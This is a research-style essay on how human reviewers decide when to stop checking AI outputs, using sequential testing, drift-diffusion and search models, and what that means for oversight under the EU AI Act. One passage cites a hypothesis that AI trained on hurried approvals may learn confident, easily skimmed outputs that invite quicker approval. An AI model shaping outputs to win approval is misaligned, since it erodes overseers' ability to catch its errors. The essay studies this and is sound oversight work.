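# When human reviewers stop checking AI outputs and what that costs oversight

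## How people review AI outputs and why checking ends early

People who use artificial intelligence (AI) at work usually look over its output before relying on it. A lawyer reads a drafted court filing, and a programmer reads a proposed code change. Someone running an AI agent, a program that carries out many steps on its own, sees a box asking for permission to delete a folder and clicks "allow". In each of these reviews, a person examines an AI output or proposed action before accepting, rating or approving it. Engineers and regulators call this arrangement a "human in the loop" and count it as a safeguard because they expect that the AI will sometimes be wrong and the person will notice.

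How often a reviewer notices an error depends a good deal on how long they look. Checking a long document completely can take as long as writing it, so reviewers stop before finishing, mostly without realizing they made a choice. Statisticians and psychologists study such choices as stopping problems, in which someone gathers evidence piece by piece, each piece takes time or effort, and at some point they stop and decide. The condition under which they stop is called their stopping rule.

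### Four places where people check AI work

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly on human ratings. Raters score or compare outputs, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. When a rater misses a flaw in an answer, training rewards the model for producing similar answers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that companies also judge deployed agents by how users behave, such as how often they disapprove of a result. If developers feed those signals back into training, a tired user who never agreed to rate outputs becomes a careless rater by approving them quickly.

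Programmers have long read each other's changes before merging them into a shared codebase, and many now review an agent's changes in the same way. The reviewer sees a diff, which lists the added and removed lines, usually next to the results of automated tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) opens with a review in which the tests pass, the diff is compact, and the run looks like a success. The record may still not show whether the tests exercised the behaviour that mattered or whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions. In the large organisations Jarmak describes, reviewers were already short of time before agents began submitting changes. Passing tests give these reviewers a reason to stop checking. Mitchell and colleagues cite work by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, and took an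 agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

In an approval request, an agent pauses and asks a person to allow its next action, such as running a command or making a payment. The person judges a proposal rather than a finished product, and some actions are hard or impossible to undo. Mitchell and colleagues describe a single user who grants permissions, judges whether each step is safe and tries to foresee its consequences, all while pursuing their own goal. After enough prompts, many users stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is called approval fatigue.

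When somebody has to sign off on a document, such as a court filing, a report or a board memo, the kind of error matters as much as the number of errors. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, separates errors of commission from errors of omission. Errors of commission, such as a fabricated citation or a misquoted source, appear in the text, where a reviewer can look them up. But if the draft omits a controlling precedent, nothing in it points to the gap, and the reviewer can find it only by redoing the research that the tool was supposed to do.

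### Counting what a review lets through

In *Counting the Bandages*, a paper about how much time AI saves, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who ask the same AI model for a one-page brief with figures from the financial reports that three companies filed with a regulator. Writing the brief by hand takes 90 minutes. One analyst checks the AI's draft against the reports, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes, which saves 28 more minutes but leaves both wrong figures in the brief.

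Suppose analysts review 100 such briefs. A flaw is any problem, such as a wrong figure, that would make the person responsible for the brief send it back if they knew about it. Clumsy wording that they would accept doesn't count. Ten of the 100 briefs contain a flaw, and the analysts find it in six of them. Three quantities describe the result.

- The error rate, written *q*, is the probability that an output contains a flaw before anyone checks it. Here it is 10 in 100, or 10%.
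- The miss rate is the share of flawed outputs whose flaw the reviewer does not find. Here it is 4 in 10, or 40%.
- The escape rate is the share of all outputs that reviewers approve with an undetected flaw. Here it is 4 in 100, or 4%.

If reviewers return or fix every error they find, the escape rate is the error rate multiplied by the miss rate. With an error rate of 10% and a miss rate of 40%, the escape rate is 4%. If nobody checks anything, the miss rate is 100% and the escape rate equals the error rate.

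The miss rate and the escape rate are easy to confuse, but they can move in opposite directions. Suppose the analysts switch to a better model that gets only two briefs in 100 wrong. They check a little less carefully and find one of the two. The escape rate has fallen from 4% to 1%, so readers get fewer wrong briefs, but the miss rate has risen from 40% to 50%, so the reviewing has got worse. Someone who watches only the escape rate will credit the reviewers with an improvement that came entirely from the model.

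A manager can't learn either number from the paperwork, which shows only that 94 briefs were approved unchanged and six were corrected. The files would look the same if only six briefs had been flawed and the reviewers had caught them all. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to audit the finished briefs independently. Lijo bases the whole measurement on such an audit, done blind after the worker has handed over the brief.

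The detection curve links these rates to time. It gives the probability that a reviewer has found a flaw that is present, as a function of the time spent checking. The curve starts at zero and climbs as the reviewer works. If all the analysts in the example stopped after the same number of minutes, their curve had reached 60% by then, and the remaining 40% is the miss rate. How fast the curve climbs depends on the flaw and on how the reviewer checks. An analyst who opens the right filing finds a wrong revenue figure almost at once. But rereading the brief will not reveal that it omits a lawsuit it should have mentioned, so the curve for that way of checking stays close to zero however long the analyst continues.

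### Three ways a check fails

The four briefs could have escaped detection for different reasons. Suppose that in one case the analyst read the page, found it plausible and never opened a filing. The analyst never started checking, even though they spent six minutes on the brief and would probably say they had reviewed it.

In two other cases, the analyst did compare figures with the filings. The figures for the first two companies matched, so the analyst concluded that the draft was sound and stopped before reaching the wrong figure, which belonged to the third company.

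In the last case, the analyst saw that a figure differed from the filing but approved the brief anyway, guessing that the AI had used a later, corrected filing. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the general tendency to go along with a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Other causes have little to do with psychology. A reviewer may gain from a quick approval, or may have no power to act on what they see. Jarmak describes advisory reviews in which a change can still go ahead after being rejected.

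Stopping models cover checks that end too early and checks that never start, which can be treated as having a stopping time of zero. They are little help with flaws that the reviewer sees and accepts. Lijo's model, for instance, assumes that a worker repairs every defect they find. This distinction affects the choice of remedy, because another ten minutes of checking might have caught the error in the third company's figures in two of the briefs, but would not have helped with the brief whose analyst had already explained the error away.

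### Why stopping early can be reasonable

The two early stops may reflect a sensible use of time rather than laziness. Giving all 100 briefs the careful analyst's extra 28 minutes, which include some repair work, would add about 47 hours of review. In 90 of the briefs, there would be no error to find. Even if the extra checking caught all ten flawed briefs, each catch would take 280 minutes. That is worthwhile if a wrong figure takes two days to unwind after a board meeting, but not if a colleague can correct it in ten minutes. For given stakes, further checking takes more time than it saves once the AI's error rate is low enough, and at that point the reviewer should stop.

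*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a theory of the whole economy around this scarcity. In their model, the cost of producing work with AI keeps falling while the cost of verifying it stays tied to human time, so the amount of work people can check becomes the bottleneck. They explain the early success of AI chat, images and short pieces of code in the same way, since a person could verify these in seconds. Agents now take on longer tasks that are slow to verify, and they argue that skipping verification can then be rational for each firm even as hidden errors accumulate for everyone. Their argument is theoretical and does not measure how much anyone checks, but it adds a condition that the arithmetic above leaves out. Stopping early is reasonable for the organisation only if the person who stops also weighs the harm from a missed error, and often that harm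 falls on whoever uses the brief next.

Reviewers also need a roughly accurate estimate of the AI's error rate, but they learn little about it from ordinary work. An analyst learns something about the AI by finding a wrong figure, but if the analyst misses it, the brief looks correct and the analyst may become slightly more confident in the AI.

### Rules that depend on the reviewer

A reviewer's decision about how much to check becomes a public matter when a law relies on that checking as a safeguard, as the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, does in Article 14. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse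 that output, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of automation bias, which is named in the article. For remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance from features such as their faces), two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late. The rules for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. They now start on 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August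 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

Most of Article 14 concerns what an overseer is able to do. It sets no minimum time for a check and no limit on the share of flaws an overseer may miss. The requirement that oversight be effective and proportionate to the risk could in principle cover both, but a company could give its staff good displays, a stop button and a briefing on automation bias, and still have reviewers who approve most outputs in a few seconds. The analyst who took six minutes had every power the article lists. Chatbot companies also rely on the reviewer, though less formally, when they tell users that the system can make mistakes and that they should check its answers.

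### From control rooms to AI agents

Researchers worried about this long before language models. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) examined industrial plants where a computer had taken over routine control and a human operator stayed on to monitor it. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it, and that operators monitor a system poorly once it has run acceptably for a long time. Managers tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The company had installed the computer because it outperformed the operator, then asked the operator to judge whether it was working properly, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". Later researchers called this decline in monitoring automation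 complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of that research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. On that account, complacency looks more like a decision about where to direct limited attention than a character flaw. The parallel with AI review is imperfect because a plant operator waits for a rare event in a continuous process, whereas a reviewer receives separate outputs and has to decide on each.

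Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand work to an agent practise it less, so they gradually lose the skill and the grasp of the situation needed to catch the agent's mistakes. They also get used to approving its work. If companies then train AI systems on those approvals, the systems may produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that encourage even quicker approval.

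The evidence they gather for this is uneven. Some comes from developers' own accounts of tedious supervision, and some from early brain recordings of people writing essays with a language model, which is a different activity from reviewing. They infer that the training loop is possible from related findings on flattery by chatbots, but do not demonstrate it in a working system. They also address several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise in the course of a long plan, and that agents change too fast for habits to settle. Adapting also depends on people finding out when they were wrong, and a missed flaw may not come to light for months, if ever.

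If Mitchell and colleagues are right even in part, reviewers catch less for two separate reasons. Habit and fatigue shorten the check, so the reviewer stops at an earlier point on the detection curve. Fading skill lowers the curve, so ten minutes of checking finds less than it did a year before. Requiring reviewers to spend longer on each output counteracts the shorter checks but does not restore the lost skill.

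## Modelling a review as evidence gathering with a stopping rule

A model of what a reviewer does between opening an output and deciding about it helps distinguish a shorter check from a less skilful one. Two models fit most reviews. In an evidence-accumulation model, the reviewer gathers many small clues, each weakly suggesting that the output is flawed or sound, and decides once the clues favour one conclusion strongly enough. In a search model, the reviewer looks for a single hidden flaw. Finding it settles the decision, while each minute without finding it makes the reviewer only slightly more confident that the output is sound. Rating a short chatbot answer or judging an approval request is mostly evidence accumulation, while checking the figures in a brief or looking for a bug in a diff is mostly search.

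### Weighing clues until they are enough

Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s for factory quality control, where an inspector tests items from a batch one at a time and wants to stop as soon as the answer is clear. The same arithmetic applies to checking an AI-written report with 200 citations. Suppose 5% of the citations contain errors if the AI looked up its sources, and 30% do if it wrote them from memory. The person responsible for the report would tolerate the lower rate but send the report back at the higher one. The reviewer opens citations at random to work out which kind of report this is.

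Each citation the reviewer checks shifts the evidence by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result in a flawed report divided by its probability in a sound one. The ratio is 30/5 = 6 for a wrong citation and 70/95, or about 0.74, for a correct one. Ratios from independent checks multiply, so it is easier to add their natural logarithms. A wrong citation then adds 1.79 to the running total, and a correct one subtracts 0.31.

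The reviewer stops when the total crosses one of two bounds. Let α be the acceptable probability of rejecting a sound report and β the acceptable probability of approving a flawed one. Wald's approximate rule is:

- reject the report once the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α);
- approve it once the total falls to ln(β/(1 − α));
- otherwise open another citation.

If α and β are both 5%, the bounds lie at +2.94 and −2.94. Ten correct citations in a row are enough for approval. After a single wrong one, the reviewer needs about six more correct citations to approve the report, and if two of the first four are wrong, the reviewer can reject it and stop. The rule is approximate because the total usually jumps past a bound instead of landing on it. Here the overshoot makes the reviewer slightly more accurate than planned, so about 3% of sound reports fail and about 4.5% of flawed ones pass.

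In *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved that no other test with error probabilities this low needs fewer observations on average, whether the report is sound or flawed. In the example, the reviewer opens about 14 citations on average when the report is sound and about 10 when it is flawed. Someone who fixed the number in advance would have to open 24 to keep both errors under 5%. A reviewer can therefore stop early on a clear case and still meet the same error limits.

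The proof assumes that the reviewer knows how often each result occurs in sound and flawed reports, and that the clues are independent. Both assumptions can easily fail with AI text. A language model writes fluently whether or not its facts are right, so a fluent paragraph is about as likely in a flawed report as in a sound one and should not change the total. A reviewer who counts each of ten fluent paragraphs slightly in the report's favour will reach the approval bound with almost no evidence about whether the report is sound.

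### The drift-diffusion model

Someone skimming a chatbot's answer usually collects faint impressions until they feel sure enough, without keeping a running total. The drift-diffusion model is the continuous version of Wald's test, in which the clues are so small and frequent that the total moves like a jittery line. Psychologists use it to explain both what people choose and how long they take.

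In each short interval dt, the evidence changes by v·dt plus random noise with variance σ²·dt. The drift *v* is the average speed at which evidence moves towards the correct answer, and σ measures how much it wobbles on the way. The reviewer starts at zero, rejects the output if the evidence reaches +*a*, and approves it if the evidence reaches −*a*. With this unbiased start,

probability of a wrong decision = 1 / (1 + exp(2va/σ²))

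mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(va/σ²)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, climbs from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows.

The error formula follows from the log-likelihood ratio, which is 2vx/σ² when the evidence stands at *x*. If flawed and sound outputs are equally common, a reviewer who has just reached a bound therefore has odds of exp(2va/σ²) to 1 of being right. The reviewer's average final position is *a* times the difference between the shares of right and wrong decisions, which equals a·tanh(va/σ²). The evidence moves by *v* per unit of time on average, so dividing this position by *v* gives the mean time.

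The table shows the effect of changing one setting at a time, with the noise fixed at σ = 1. The time units are arbitrary.

| Setting | Flawed outputs approved | Sound outputs rejected | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0.1, a = 10, unbiased start | 11.9% | 11.9% | 76 |
| Bounds halved (a = 5) | 26.9% | 26.9% | 23 |
| Drift doubled (v = 0.2) | 1.8% | 1.8% | 48 |
| Start halfway to approval | 35.6% | 3.2% | 79 if flawed, 44 if sound |

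Drift combines the reviewer's skill with the legibility of the output. An experienced programmer extracts evidence from a diff faster than a novice does, and both are faster with a tidy diff than with a tangled one. Doubling the drift makes decisions quicker and more accurate. If drift halves, for example because the reviewer's skill has faded, the reviewer must set the bounds twice as wide to stay at 11.9% errors, and the mean time rises fourfold, from 76 units to 305.

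The distance to the bounds represents how cautious the reviewer is. Halving it cuts the time taken by about 70% but more than doubles the errors. Reviewers make this trade when they are hurried or have been told that speed matters.

The starting point represents prior trust. A reviewer who begins halfway to approval approves sound outputs much faster and seldom rejects them by mistake, but also approves more than a third of the flawed ones. In the citation example, the starting point depends on the believed error rate, which is the reviewer's estimate of how often outputs are flawed. Suppose the reviewer approves a report once its probability of being flawed falls below 5%. If the reviewer believes that half of all reports are flawed, approval takes ten correct citations in a row. At a believed error rate of 10%, three are enough. At 4%, the starting point is already past the approval bound,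 so the reviewer approves the report without opening any citations, which is sensible if the belief is right.

Laboratory work gives these readings some support. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) summarises which experimental changes affect which parameter. Asking people to be accurate rather than fast raises their bounds. Making one answer more common, or giving one kind of mistake worse consequences, biases them towards an answer. Making the material easier to tell apart raises the rate at which evidence builds up. Strickland, Boag and colleagues add that, in practice, a change rarely affects only one parameter.

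The drift-diffusion model is a natural starting point for asking how people ought to decide, as well as how they do. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues) analysed six models of choosing between two options and showed that five of them reduce to the drift-diffusion model, which is the most accurate procedure for a given speed and the fastest for a given accuracy. But fixed bounds are best only when the noise is constant, the penalty for time is constant, and the drift has only two possible values, one for each answer (Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues, 2019, *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model*). AI outputs don't meet the last condition, because some flaws are obvious and others subtle. When cases vary in difficulty, a long stretch without a clear answer suggests that the current case is hard, so the best bounds change over time. They may also change as a deadline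 approaches.

### Searching for a single hidden flaw

Evidence that a revenue figure in a financial brief is wrong arrives all at once, when the reviewer compares the figure with the company's filing. Lijo's brief-checking example is of this kind, and Lijo models it with a law that the search theorist Koopman published in 1946. The law gives one possible detection curve, in which the probability of having found a flaw after *t* minutes, if one is present, is 1 − exp(−t/κ), where κ is the mean search time. With κ = 5 minutes, a reviewer has found 63% of the flaws after five minutes, 86% after ten and 98% after twenty.

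A reviewer who has searched for *t* minutes and found nothing wants to know how likely it is that a flaw remains. There are two ways to end up in that position:

- the output contained a flaw and the reviewer missed it, which has probability q·exp(−t/κ);
- the output was sound, which has probability 1 − q.

The probability that a flaw remains is the share of the total that comes from missed flaws:

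q·exp(−t/κ) / (1 − q + q·exp(−t/κ))

If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each of 100 briefs, with an error rate of 10% and a mean search time of five minutes, they will find the flaw in 8.6 of the ten flawed briefs on average. The other 1.4 are among the 91.4 briefs that look clean, so a clean-looking brief has a 1.5% chance of being flawed. That chance would be 3.9% after five minutes and 0.2% after twenty. The miss rate after ten minutes is much higher, at 13.5%, because it is a share of the flawed briefs only.

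On a logarithmic scale, this search closely resembles the drift-diffusion model. The log-odds that the output is flawed start at ln(q/(1 − q)) and fall steadily by 1/κ every minute, without noise, until the reviewer finds a flaw and they jump to certainty. Approval times could distinguish the two models. A reviewer who searches until the probability of a remaining flaw drops below a chosen level will always give up after the same amount of time, so approved outputs of the same kind should all take about equally long. In the drift-diffusion model, approval times vary with the clues the reviewer happens to encounter.

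How much finding nothing should reassure a reviewer depends on κ. Suppose the reviewer assumes that the flaw takes five minutes on average to find, but this brief's flaw is an omission that takes 50 minutes on average with the method in use. After ten minutes of finding nothing, the chance that the flaw is still there is 8.3%, not the 1.5% implied by the reviewer's assumption. The reviewer has learned very little, but the search feels the same as one that would probably have found the flaw.

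Lijo's version makes three simplifying assumptions that matter in practice. It assumes that an output has at most one flaw worth worrying about, that reviewers never mistake something harmless for a flaw, and that a flaw still hidden is as likely to be found in the next minute as it was in the first. The last assumption suits a reviewer who samples a document at random better than one who reads it once from beginning to end, because the second reviewer makes steady progress and then has little left to find. When Lijo tried detection curves with other shapes, the simple formula for the best checking time no longer held. Lijo tested predictions from the model only on AI reviewers, so κ still has to be measured for human reviewers.

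### How people decide to give up looking

For decades, psychologists have studied how people decide to quit a visual search, in which they look for a target among distracting items and report whether it is there. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* (Clarke, Nowakowska and Hunt, 2019) reviews this work and treats quitting as a trade-off between saving time and missing the target. When people stop depends largely on how likely they think a target is and how much they would mind missing it. They are especially likely to miss rare targets, which is known as the low-prevalence effect.

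Early stopping rules came from research on foraging animals. In Charnov's marginal value theorem, an animal leaves a patch once its rate of finding food there falls below the average it expects elsewhere. Critics pointed out that the animal would have to know how the food is distributed before looking for it. A later rule requires less knowledge. The forager leaves when too much time has passed since its last find. This rule may describe the review of outputs with several flaws better than Lijo's search model does. Under this rule, a reviewer who finds a mistake on page one keeps going, but one who finds none in the first three pages stops, even if page four is full of errors.

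In guided search, a well-known model of searches for a single target, people inspect the most promising items first and quit when no remaining item looks promising enough. They adjust that threshold with experience, searching longer when they make too many errors and less when they make few. They also learn how long successful searches usually take and become more inclined to guess once that time has passed. These adjustments depend on people finding out how often they are wrong. Reviewers of AI outputs seldom find this out, so they have little reason to search longer.

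Search habits also vary widely between people. In one experiment that Clarke and colleagues describe, half of each display was so easy that looking at it was pointless. About a third of the participants came close to the ideal strategy, another third did worse than chance, and the rest fell in between. On average they appeared to search at random, although almost none of them did. When the team gave 64 people three different search tasks, each person performed consistently within a task, but doing well on one did not predict doing well on another. A manager should therefore hesitate to assign a reviewer one search time for every kind of output, or to assume that a good code reviewer will be good at checking contracts.

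In visual search, a salient distractor may change how people accumulate evidence rather than their threshold for quitting. Moher had earlier found that a large, brightly coloured distractor makes people miss more targets (12.6% instead of 8.8%) and report "absent" sooner, which researchers took to mean that it lowered the quitting threshold. In *Salient distractors influence information accrual rather than quitting threshold in visual search*, Becker, Moher and colleagues (2025) asked people to find a vertical blue bar among tilted ones. When a big red bar was tilted like the ordinary distractors, people again missed more targets and reported "absent" sooner. When it was vertical, like the target, they took longer to report "absent", and in the first of the two experiments they also missed fewer targets. A lower quitting threshold cannot explain both results.

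Becker and colleagues propose that evidence drifts slowly towards "absent" while a person inspects distractors, then jumps towards "present" when they find the target. In their model, a striking object pushes the evidence early on towards whichever answer it suggests. Their simulation of this process reproduced the pattern, but they chose its parameters by hand rather than estimating them from the data.

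AI outputs also have striking features, such as a row of green ticks above a diff or a confident summary at the top of a report. If these act like the big red bar, they push reviewers towards judging the output sound before they read any of it, so reviewers approve early even though they are as cautious as ever. Showing the ticks after the reading would then help more than asking reviewers to take greater care. Nobody seems to have run this experiment with documents or code.

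### Where trust in AI enters the process

The experiments that have estimated these parameters disagree about which one should represent trust, although the starting point is a convenient choice. In *A race to belief*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) asked 102 Colombian university students whether they would rather consult an AI or a person in 30 short hypothetical situations. The students answered with a slider, and the researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model to their choices and response times. For factual questions, the evidence drifted strongly towards the AI (an average of −1.26, where negative values favour the AI). For personal and social questions, it drifted towards the human (+0.70). The starting point was almost exactly neutral in both cases, and the bounds differed only modestly. In this model, the students formed their preference for AI on factual questions quickly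 while thinking about the question, rather than starting with it.

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas suggest that the fast drift reflects low vigilance, meaning that people defer to AI on facts without much scrutiny. Their experiment cannot show this, because the students only chose whom to ask and had no AI answer to scrutinise. No choice was right or wrong, so drift here measures strength of preference, not skill at detecting flaws. The study also reports that drift correlated with how far each student moved the slider (r = 0.74), but the slider recorded both the choice and its strength, so some correlation was to be expected.

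*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest thing to a fitted model of people judging AI outputs. In two experiments with 46 participants each, people recruited online viewed X-rays of limbs, each with a label such as "AI: Fractured" or the same verdict attributed to humans. They pressed one key to agree or another to disagree, and saw a prompt to hurry if they took too long. They responded more slowly to AI labels than to human ones, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 in the second. In the model, this delay came from higher bounds, meaning that people wanted slightly more evidence before deciding about an AI label. Evidence built up at the same rate for both sources.

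This extra caution was small, and the evidence for it was less clear in the second experiment than in the first. Participants' general tendency to agree with advice, whoever gave it, was five to 30 times as large. They accepted 26% of the wrong labels in the first experiment and 22% in the second. Some tendency to agree was reasonable, since the labels were right about 60 to 65% of the time. But most workplaces would soon stop using an AI with that record, and the experiments provide little evidence about reviewers who have watched a system get nearly everything right for months.

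Strickland and colleagues describe a third possibility, from experiments in which people judged whether two aircraft were on course to come too close. An automated aid's recommendation could add evidence for the answer it favoured or slow the build-up of evidence for the opposite answer. The effect was largely this slowing when the aid was no better than the people using it, but they began to treat its advice as positive evidence when it was more reliable. For a reviewer, this would mean that an AI's verdict makes contrary evidence count for less while the reviewer is looking at it. Given the arithmetic above, telling such a reviewer to be more careful is a slow way to recover accuracy, because it raises the bounds but leaves the drift low.

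All of these findings could be true, because choosing an adviser, judging a one-word label and combining an aid's view with one's own are quite different tasks. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) takes a simpler approach that leaves out time. It treats accepting advice as signal detection, with one number for how well a person tells correct advice from incorrect and another for their general readiness to accept it. Leaning towards acceptance improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can worsen them when it is less accurate. This model separates poor judgement from excessive readiness to agree, but it cannot predict how long a person will spend checking.

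### Whether the models carry over to long reviews

All of these experiments involved quick decisions, whereas a reviewer may spend an hour on a contract. *Age differences in diffusion model parameters*, a meta-analysis, lists four assumptions behind the drift-diffusion model: evidence accumulates continuously, the decision has a single stage, the parameters stay constant, and responses are fast. A long review violates all four. Evidence arrives intermittently, such as when the reviewer opens a source and finds that it doesn't support the claim. The work has several stages, including reading, choosing what to verify and interpreting the results. The reviewer's skill and caution change as they tire or reach an unfamiliar topic.

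Even small departures from the model's assumptions can worsen its fit. *Vision for the blind* examined a standard laboratory task in which people judge the direction of moving dots and need about 400 milliseconds to take in the motion. The usual model assumes that evidence arrives at full strength from the start, but a version in which it built up gradually fitted the data better. If 400 milliseconds is enough to affect the fit, the time stamps of an hour-long document review are not a reliable basis for estimating a drift rate.

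Some evidence comes from richer tasks. *Knowing When to Move* (2026) reviews applications of these models to human behaviour in traffic, although such decisions still take seconds. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* reports on a task in which participants gathered evidence in countable steps to pick out a hostile ship. Those who took more steps were more accurate on average (r = 0.47), but this compares different people, and careful people may be more accurate for other reasons. An automated aid cut the average from 20.0 steps to 15.9 while accuracy rose, much as the models would predict if the aid increased drift.

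No study appears to have fitted either model to people reviewing long AI outputs, so applying the models to such reviews is an extrapolation. Wald and Wolfowitz's theorem holds however long each observation takes, provided the observations are independent. The formula for the probability that a flaw remains applies Bayes' rule to a detection curve, and it works with a measured curve of any shape if the measured miss rate replaces exp(−t/κ). However, the exponential shape of the curve, the constant drift and the predicted spread of decision times need testing.

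One way to keep the useful parts is to treat a long review as a series of short ones, with a larger decision about when to end the whole review. Clarke and colleagues distinguish two stopping decisions in visual search: when to move the eyes from the present spot, and when to abandon the search. A person checking a brief similarly decides when they have looked at one figure for long enough, and separately whether to check another figure or sign off. Evidence accumulation is a plausible account of the small decisions, and the search model is a plausible account of the large one. Rereading fits awkwardly into both, because a reviewer's second look at the same sentence doesn't provide independent evidence. Both models also omit the reviewer's choice between weak evidence that takes little effort to get, such as rereading, and strong evidence that takes more, such as opening the original filing.

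Reviewers can also stop and ask for more information, an option that a two-bound model lacks. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed developers about reviewing proposed code changes written by people and by AI. The technical reasons for pausing were much the same for both, but 29.3% of respondents chose uncertainty about who owned the change as a main reason to pause on AI-written code, against 14.6% for human-written code. These are questionnaire answers, not observed behaviour. Still, a reviewer who sends a change back with "who has tested this?" has neither approved nor rejected it. Models with a separate accumulator for each possible response, like those Strickland and colleagues use, could include a request for more information as a third option.

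Approval requests for AI agents would be the easiest place to test the drift-diffusion model on real reviews. They are short, have two main answers and leave a time stamp, and Fudenberg and colleagues show how to recover drift and bounds from choices and decision times alone. But recorded times can overstate decision times, because a person may have been reading email for most of the 40 seconds before they clicked "allow". And if users approve nearly everything, the logs contain too few refusals to estimate the bounds well, so a researcher would have to add some requests that a careful user should refuse.

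## Calculating how long checking is worth the time

A reviewer who knows how quickly checking finds flaws, and how much harm a missed flaw does, can calculate when to stop. The calculation uses the search model's exponential detection curve to weigh one more minute of checking against the harm it is likely to prevent.

### The break-even error rate

Let *R* be the time it takes to repair a flaw the reviewer finds, and *c* the total time anyone later spends dealing with a missed flaw. For the one-page financial brief, suppose that correcting a wrong figure takes 10 minutes before the brief goes out, and that undoing the damage afterwards takes 600 minutes. Finding the flaw in time then saves *c* − *R* = 590 minutes.

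Another minute of checking can find a flaw only if one is still there. If the probability of a remaining flaw is *p* and the mean search time is κ minutes, the reviewer has a chance of about p/κ of finding it in the next minute. That minute saves p(c − R)/κ minutes on average and costs one, so it is worth spending as long as

p > κ/(c − R)

The quantity on the right is the break-even error rate, written q†. With a mean search time of five minutes, it is 5/590, or 0.85%. The reviewer should keep checking until the chance of a remaining flaw drops below 0.85%. If the AI gets fewer than 0.85% of briefs wrong, checking them takes more time than it saves.

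The break-even rate depends heavily on the kind of flaw. It is 4.5% for a mistake that takes only two hours to undo. For an omission that takes 50 minutes on average to find, it is 8.5% even if missing the omission would waste the full 600 minutes, so looking for such omissions is worth the time only if at least one brief in twelve has one.

### Choosing a checking time in advance

Lijo turns this rule into a checking time for reviewers who decide beforehand how long to spend and keep reading even after they find a flaw. Before they start, the probability that the output contains a flaw they will still not have found after *V* minutes is q·exp(−V/κ). Setting this equal to q† and solving for *V* gives the best checking time:

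V* = κ · ln(q/q†)

If *q* is below q†, the best checking time is zero. An error rate of 10% is 11.8 times the break-even rate, so the reviewer should spend 5 × ln 11.8 = 12.3 minutes on each brief.

A brief reviewed this way takes up an average of 18.3 minutes, counting checking, repairs and later damage, compared with 60 minutes if nobody checks it. The exact checking time matters less than whether anyone checks at all. Halving it would raise the total to 24.3 minutes, and doubling it would raise the total to 26.1.

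Lijo credits the mathematics to search theory, which Koopman and others developed for the US Navy to hunt submarines during the Second World War. Koopman (1957) worked out how to divide a limited amount of searching among many places. *Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) explains that the best search for a lost object begins where the object is most likely to be and gradually widens, while the searchers keep returning to the most likely area. For a pile of AI outputs, the same principle means skipping those unlikely to be flawed and checking each of the others until the chance that it still has a flaw falls to a common level, q†.

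Software engineers arrived at the same formula around 1980, when Goel and Okumoto asked how long to test a program before releasing it. Their rule, restated in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (Awasthi and Chaudhary, 2009), uses the expected number of faults instead of the error rate, so it also covers outputs with several flaws. If a diff contains two bugs on average, with the same costs and search time as before, the reviewer should spend 27 minutes on it. Below the break-even level, testing is not worthwhile under this rule.

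Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, published a similar rule for AI outputs five months before Lijo. They also put a value on the reviewer's time, because a minute spent on one output delays everything waiting behind it. Doubling that value doubles the break-even rate and shortens the check in the example by 3.5 minutes. They also let the reviewer judge each draft's risk at a glance, from signs such as vague citations or missing calculations, and skip any draft below a threshold. In one of their calculations, risky drafts become more common, which lengthens the queue and raises the value of the reviewer's time. The threshold for checking a draft then rises from a 10.6% chance of error to 32.9%, so reviewers leave more drafts unchecked even though more of them are wrong.

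### Why a better AI may not reduce escaped flaws

The table shows what happens to the financial briefs as the AI improves, assuming the reviewer always knows the current error rate and spends the optimal amount of time checking.

| Error rate | Best checking time | Miss rate | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 2.8% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 8.5% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 min | 28% | 0.85% |
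| 1% | 0.8 min | 85% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 100% | 0.5% |

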